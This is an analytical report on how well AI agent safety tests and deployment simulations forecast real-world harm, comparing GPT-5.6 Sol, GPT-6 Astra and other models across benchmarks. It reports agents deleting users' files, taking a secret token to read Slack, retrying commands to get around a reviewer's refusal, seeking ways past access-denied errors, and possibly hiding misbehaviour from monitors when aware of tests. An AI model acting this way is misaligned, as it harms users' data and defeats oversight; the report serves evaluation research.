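Even a complete count of public reports might not have settled the question. Suppose GPT-5.5 had caused two reported deletions and Sol five over the same number of episodes. If the two models were equally dangerous, Sol would still account for five or more of the seven deletions about 23% of the time.

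The simulation is better evidence that Sol's behaviour changed, because both models continued the same sessions. User growth or a viral post could not have affected that comparison. The simulation shows that Sol overstepped more often in general, but not that it deleted home directories more often. Ultra mode could also raise the number of mishaps per session without raising the risk per command, because a session with several subagents runs more commands.

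Sol probably overstepped more than GPT-5.5. It is plausible that it also deleted customers' files at a higher rate, but this has not been proven. OpenAI could check by comparing how often full-access Codex sessions with each model lost files outside the project, using sessions from the same weeks and for similar work.

### The comparison with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI published a similar simulation for Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra. Both models continued 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks, starting each task from the same point. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135%) and Astra received 34 (0.063%), which is 53% fewer. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the flags are treated as independent, the plausible range for the reduction is about 30% to 69%.

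Sol's rate of 0.135% for all kinds of level 3 misbehaviour is lower than the 0.25% that Mowshowitz read from the earlier chart for one kind alone. His reading may be imprecise, but the true rate may also have differed between the two sets of sessions. The earlier sessions came from work with GPT-5.5 and the pre-final Sol, while the later ones came from several models and had to include at least one tool call. OpenAI noticed other signs that the conversations had changed. It had also increased its misbehaviour categories from 6 to 11, though that would be more likely to raise Sol's rate than to lower it. Neither rate is a fixed property of Sol, so comparing two models on the same tasks is more informative than either rate.

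The reliance on written reasoning could also bias this comparison, this time in the newer model's favour. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags, but a model could have been aware without writing it down. METR had warned in June that if later models seemed to misbehave much less, they might have learned to evade detection.

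Credential searching became more common, even though the total number of flags fell. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A company worried about a repeat of the PocketOS deletion, which began with a stray token, might care more about this increase than about the overall drop.

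The Astra card also contains new results for Sol from simulated office work, such as email, web browsing and sales. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items. It ran them with and without the policy that tells the model when to ask for confirmation. Users get the policy by default.

| Outcome | Sol without the policy | Sol with the policy | Astra without the policy | Astra with the policy |
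|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results came too late to forecast the July deletions, and they might have misled people if OpenAI had published them earlier. Sol took no destructive actions under the default policy, but the tests covered browsers and office software, and the July losses happened in coding sessions. Sol's 7.4% rate of unauthorised transactions also looks much worse than the 0.98 it scored in the July card for confirming financial transactions, probably because the newer tests were designed to cause mistakes.

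Other tests in the Astra card measured what the models do when something blocks them. In one test, Codex's automatic reviewer had just refused an action. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. In another, the agent hit a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for another way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations.

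The card repeats the warning that the simulation doesn't directly measure safety outside OpenAI. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the company would monitor all of Astra's tool use for misalignment when customers use it, as it already did internally. If OpenAI publishes the results, outsiders will be able to compare a forecast for a coding agent with what the agent did when customers used it.

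## Are sandbox scores better at ranking models than at forecasting harm?

GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved at very different rates in OpenAI's simulated coding work and in its difficult office tests, but GPT-6 Astra had a lower rate than Sol in both. Results like these suggest trusting a test's ranking of models and ignoring its absolute rates, which depend on how many traps the designers set.

Sandbox scores rank models correctly if the differences between the test and real use change every model's unsafe-action rate by the same factor, for example because hazards are equally rare in real work for all of them.

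The models' ranking can change if the test distorts one model's unsafe-action rate more than another's. In a hypothetical example, models A and B both act unsafely in 1% of hazardous episodes when they suspect a test. When they don't, A does so in 4% and B in 3%. If A recognises tests sufficiently more often than B, it could have the lower rate in the sandbox despite having the higher rate when neither suspects a test.

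| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes it recognises | 80% | 20% |
| Unsafe rate in the test | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6% | 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 3% = 2.6% |
| Unsafe rate in real use | 4% | 3% |

The test wrongly ranks A as safer than B. A's real rate is a third higher than B's, but the test lowers A's rate to 40% of its real value and B's only to 87%. If both models recognised 80% of the episodes as tests, A would score 1.6% and B 1.4%, which is the right order. The order would also be right if the real rates were further apart. If A's were 10%, for example, it would score 2.8% in the test, slightly worse than B.

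Models seem to differ in how often they notice that they are being tested. In *SayDo*, most of the episodes in which a model's reasoning showed suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the GPT models revealed too little of their reasoning for a fair comparison.

### Rankings and scaffolds

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that rankings are sturdier than scores. The study used benchmarks of whether agents complete tasks, and predicted each agent's full score from its results on a subset of the tasks. When the prediction formula came from agents in other scaffolds, it still put about 90% of pairs in the right order, but its estimates of the scores became much less accurate. On one web-browsing benchmark, they were worse than giving every agent the average score, while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0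 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.)

This result is weaker evidence for trusting sandbox rankings than it seems. The subset of tasks came from the benchmark whose ranking it had to reproduce, and each agent had already run those tasks in its own scaffold. The study therefore shows that evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks, but not that a model would keep its rank in another scaffold or in real use.

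Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined what happens to a model's rank when the scaffold changes, using 22 benchmarks of task success. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't affect the order. The trouble comes from scaffolds that suit some models better than others, and running more tasks can't remove it. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed:

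*M ÷ (M + S/n)*

*M* is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, *S* is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and *n* is the number of scaffolds tested. If *M* and *S* are equal, reliability is at most 0.5 with one scaffold and at most 0.8 with four.

In the real data, the reliability of rankings of underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by less than 0.1. But rankings of complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Customers can therefore trust a ranking of products more than a ranking of the models inside them.

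In small tests, chance also affects the rankings. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o tied with one Claude model in one scaffold, tied with another in a second, and came last in a third. But there were only 15 tasks, and rerunning one model in one scaffold changed its score by two tasks.

For safety, the clearest reversal comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). The paper tested six models for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and similar faults. One scaffold splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Together, those changes would reverse any lead of up to 35 points that Claude had over Llama. The scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options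 when splitting questions, so part of the change comes from how the test posed the questions rather than how the models would treat a user.

### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models in a common order. The table shows scores for five of the models on three of the benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is less safe.

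| Model | AgentHarm: harmful requests | AgentDojo: hidden instructions | ODCV-Bench: breaking rules to meet a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Of the 12 models, Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. The researchers measured overall agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when every benchmark gives the same order. They got 0.10, which is below the average of about 0.25 for four random orders. The fourth benchmark contributed little, because ten of the 12 models tied for first place with a score of zero.

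The disagreement is not surprising, because a model that refuses to help criminals may still follow an instruction hidden in an email. The ODCV-Bench column is the most relevant to mishaps, because that benchmark involves no attacker and tests whether an agent under pressure to hit a target ignores legal or ethical limits. If a customer worried about deleted databases chose by the AgentDojo column, they would pick Grok 4.20, which broke such limits more often than any other model.

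Tests of the same behaviour agree much better. Within AgentDojo, model rankings from four simulated workplaces correlated at 0.76 to 0.92. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful requests, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. Their results also show that correlations based on a few models can easily be misleading. Across seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed to do worse on a test of judging recorded agent runs (a correlation of −0.64), but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

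Chat benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison of scores and ranks. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on five benchmarks, pairing each benchmark's questions with every benchmark's grader. On one set of questions, the share of the same answers marked unsafe ranged from 12% to 97% depending on the grader, so the absolute rate depended on the grader at least as much as on the models.

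The ranking was more stable, but only at the top and bottom. Gemma-2-9B-IT was always among the three safest models, and two models with their safety training deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one model adapted for finance moved across nine places depending on the combination. These ranks exclude the grader behind the 97%, which flagged nearly everything. Customers choosing among well-known agents are unlikely to consider one with its safety training removed, so they are probably comparing models in the middle, where the ranking is less reliable.

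### A test built from public conversations

None of these studies compares a ranking with what happened in real use. Li, Fung and colleagues note that nobody had validated the agent benchmarks they reviewed against real incidents. The closest to such a comparison is an OpenAI experiment, described in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). Only developers can run deployment simulation with private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried a public substitute, WildChat, which has a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

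Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final answer to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A grading model checked the answers for 19 categories of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in each model's real ChatGPT traffic. They ranked the five models within each category by WildChat rate and again by real rate. Across 18 categories, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57.

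That is much better than chance, but not good enough to choose a model by. With five models, a test that swapped the safest with the third safest and got everything else right would score 0.6, yet a customer who relied on it would buy the third-safest model. Williams and colleagues give a more direct figure from a similar analysis, in which WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

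The estimates of absolute rates were surprisingly accurate, wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. This seems to contradict the idea that tests are better at ranking models than at estimating rates, although rates differ far more between kinds of misbehaviour than between successive models, as in OpenAI's private forecasts. For example, the real rates of disallowed violent content in GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 7.7, 11.3, 11.4 and 13.7 per 100,000 answers. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of two still shows that the problem is rare, but it can easily put those four models in the wrong order.

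### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. This time GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios. For those 11 models, the two rankings correlated at 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs.

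The tests could hardly look more different. Petri's scenarios run over many turns and try to provoke serious misconduct such as deception or resisting oversight. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations have no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations:

- Ordinary chats may reveal a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high.
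- Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. Both tests would then measure general quality, and Petri's ranking would say less about serious misconduct than its scenarios suggest.

The researchers don't know which explanation is right. The models' ages could also contribute. If safety training has improved over time, any two reasonable tests will tend to rank newer models above older ones.

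On either explanation, the two tests agree with each other, but neither has been shown to correlate with harm. A model could score well on both by admitting uncertainty and refusing politely, and still delete the wrong folder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which error-prone models scored similarly on benchmarks to more reliable ones, which implies that some harms appear only after release.

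Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for the behaviour closest to agents' work. For six forms of dishonesty in ChatGPT, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. The six are misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. The same post gives an average error of only 3.6 times for all the misalignment categories, including these six, so the two averages must be calculated differently, and a few extreme misses may account for much of the 37. If old chats predict even ChatGPT's dishonesty poorly, they are unlikely to show which coding agent will destroy the most data.

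### Fitting test scores to real rates

A test with the wrong absolute figures could still produce a forecast if someone worked out how to convert them. A developer that knows past models' test scores, *x*, and their real rates, *q*, can fit a line to the logarithms:

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

The slope *α* describes how strongly the real rate responds to the score, and *β* sets the scale. Suppose *α* is 1 and past models that failed 10% of a test caused one mishap per 100,000 real episodes. A new model that fails 5% should cause one per 200,000. In this case *β* includes the combined effect of everything the sandbox omits, from exposure to recovery. The developer doesn't have to measure these factors separately, but the forecast fails if any of them changes. For example, if a product starts giving its agent access to users' home directories, the old *β* no longer applies.

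Williams and colleagues tried this for nine kinds of harmful content, as a rival to their simulation. For each kind, they fitted a line to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2's scores on difficult prompts and used it to forecast GPT-5.4's real rate. Five of the results, per 100,000 answers, were:

| Content | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, calibrated forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 11.4 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
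| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Seven of the nine forecasts were within a factor of about two of the real rate, which is impressive for a test whose raw failure rates are hundreds of times too high. But the median error was a factor of about 1.9, and using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecasts would have reduced it to about 1.4.

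The two bad forecasts show why the method is fragile. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing was 0.0%, while earlier models had failed between 8% and 16% of the time. The forecast extended the line far beyond the three points it was fitted to and predicted that the problem would almost vanish, but the real rate barely changed. For extremism, the earlier models' failure rates were all zero, so they could not show how the real rate varied.

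Three models are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns, because a line can pass through any two points and only the third can reveal a bad fit. Waiting for more models only partly helps, because the test changes in the meantime. OpenAI had to recalculate GPT-5's scores after changing its graders. Without such a correction, a stricter grader that doubled a model's score would also double its forecast when *α* is 1, even if the model's behavior hadn't changed. Training a model on situations like those in the test can also change how its score relates to real-world harm, as OpenAI's destructive-actions scores suggest.

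Researchers can't use public data to fit a relationship between agents' sandbox scores for destructive actions and the harm they cause in real use. OpenAI has published scores on its destructive-actions test for ten models, but no figures for how often those models destroyed customers' work.

### Choosing a model, blocking a release, pricing insurance

A customer choosing between agents only needs to know how they rank on safety. Sandbox scores can show this if the agents run in the scaffolds the customer would use, the hazards resemble those in the customer's work, and the scores are far apart. Using the scores to reject a clearly worse agent is safer than using them to pick the best of several similar ones. If two agents have similar scores, it may be more sensible to choose between them on price or permission controls.

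A developer deciding whether to block a release can also learn from how the new model ranks against the old one when both run on the same test with the same grader. A clear rise in unsafe actions is a good reason to delay, whatever the real-world rate. But a new model can be safer than the old one and still not safe enough, so the developer also needs an absolute standard. Gringras argues against using a single combined safety score for this. The score's estimated reliability was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so it could be almost entirely unreliable or quite reliable.

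Passing a test is also weaker evidence when the failure it tests for is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a developer's beliefs. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time, then sees no failures in 520 independent trials. The probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 43%. But after a single serious failure, a developer may reasonably hold a release until it understands the cause.

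An insurer can't price risk from a ranking alone. Yu and colleagues give an example from a test of chatbots' replies to teenagers in suicide-attempt scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the estimated total burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. An insurer would have to charge the two developers very different premiums despite their identical scores.

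For agents, an insurer could start with past claims from similar companies and use sandbox scores to adjust the premium. If one agent's unsafe-action rate were half another's in the customer's own setup, a modest discount might be justified, but halving the premium would assume that the real-world rate was also half. The insurer would also want to know whether the customer keeps backups that the agent can't reach, because backups could affect the size of a claim more than the choice of model does.
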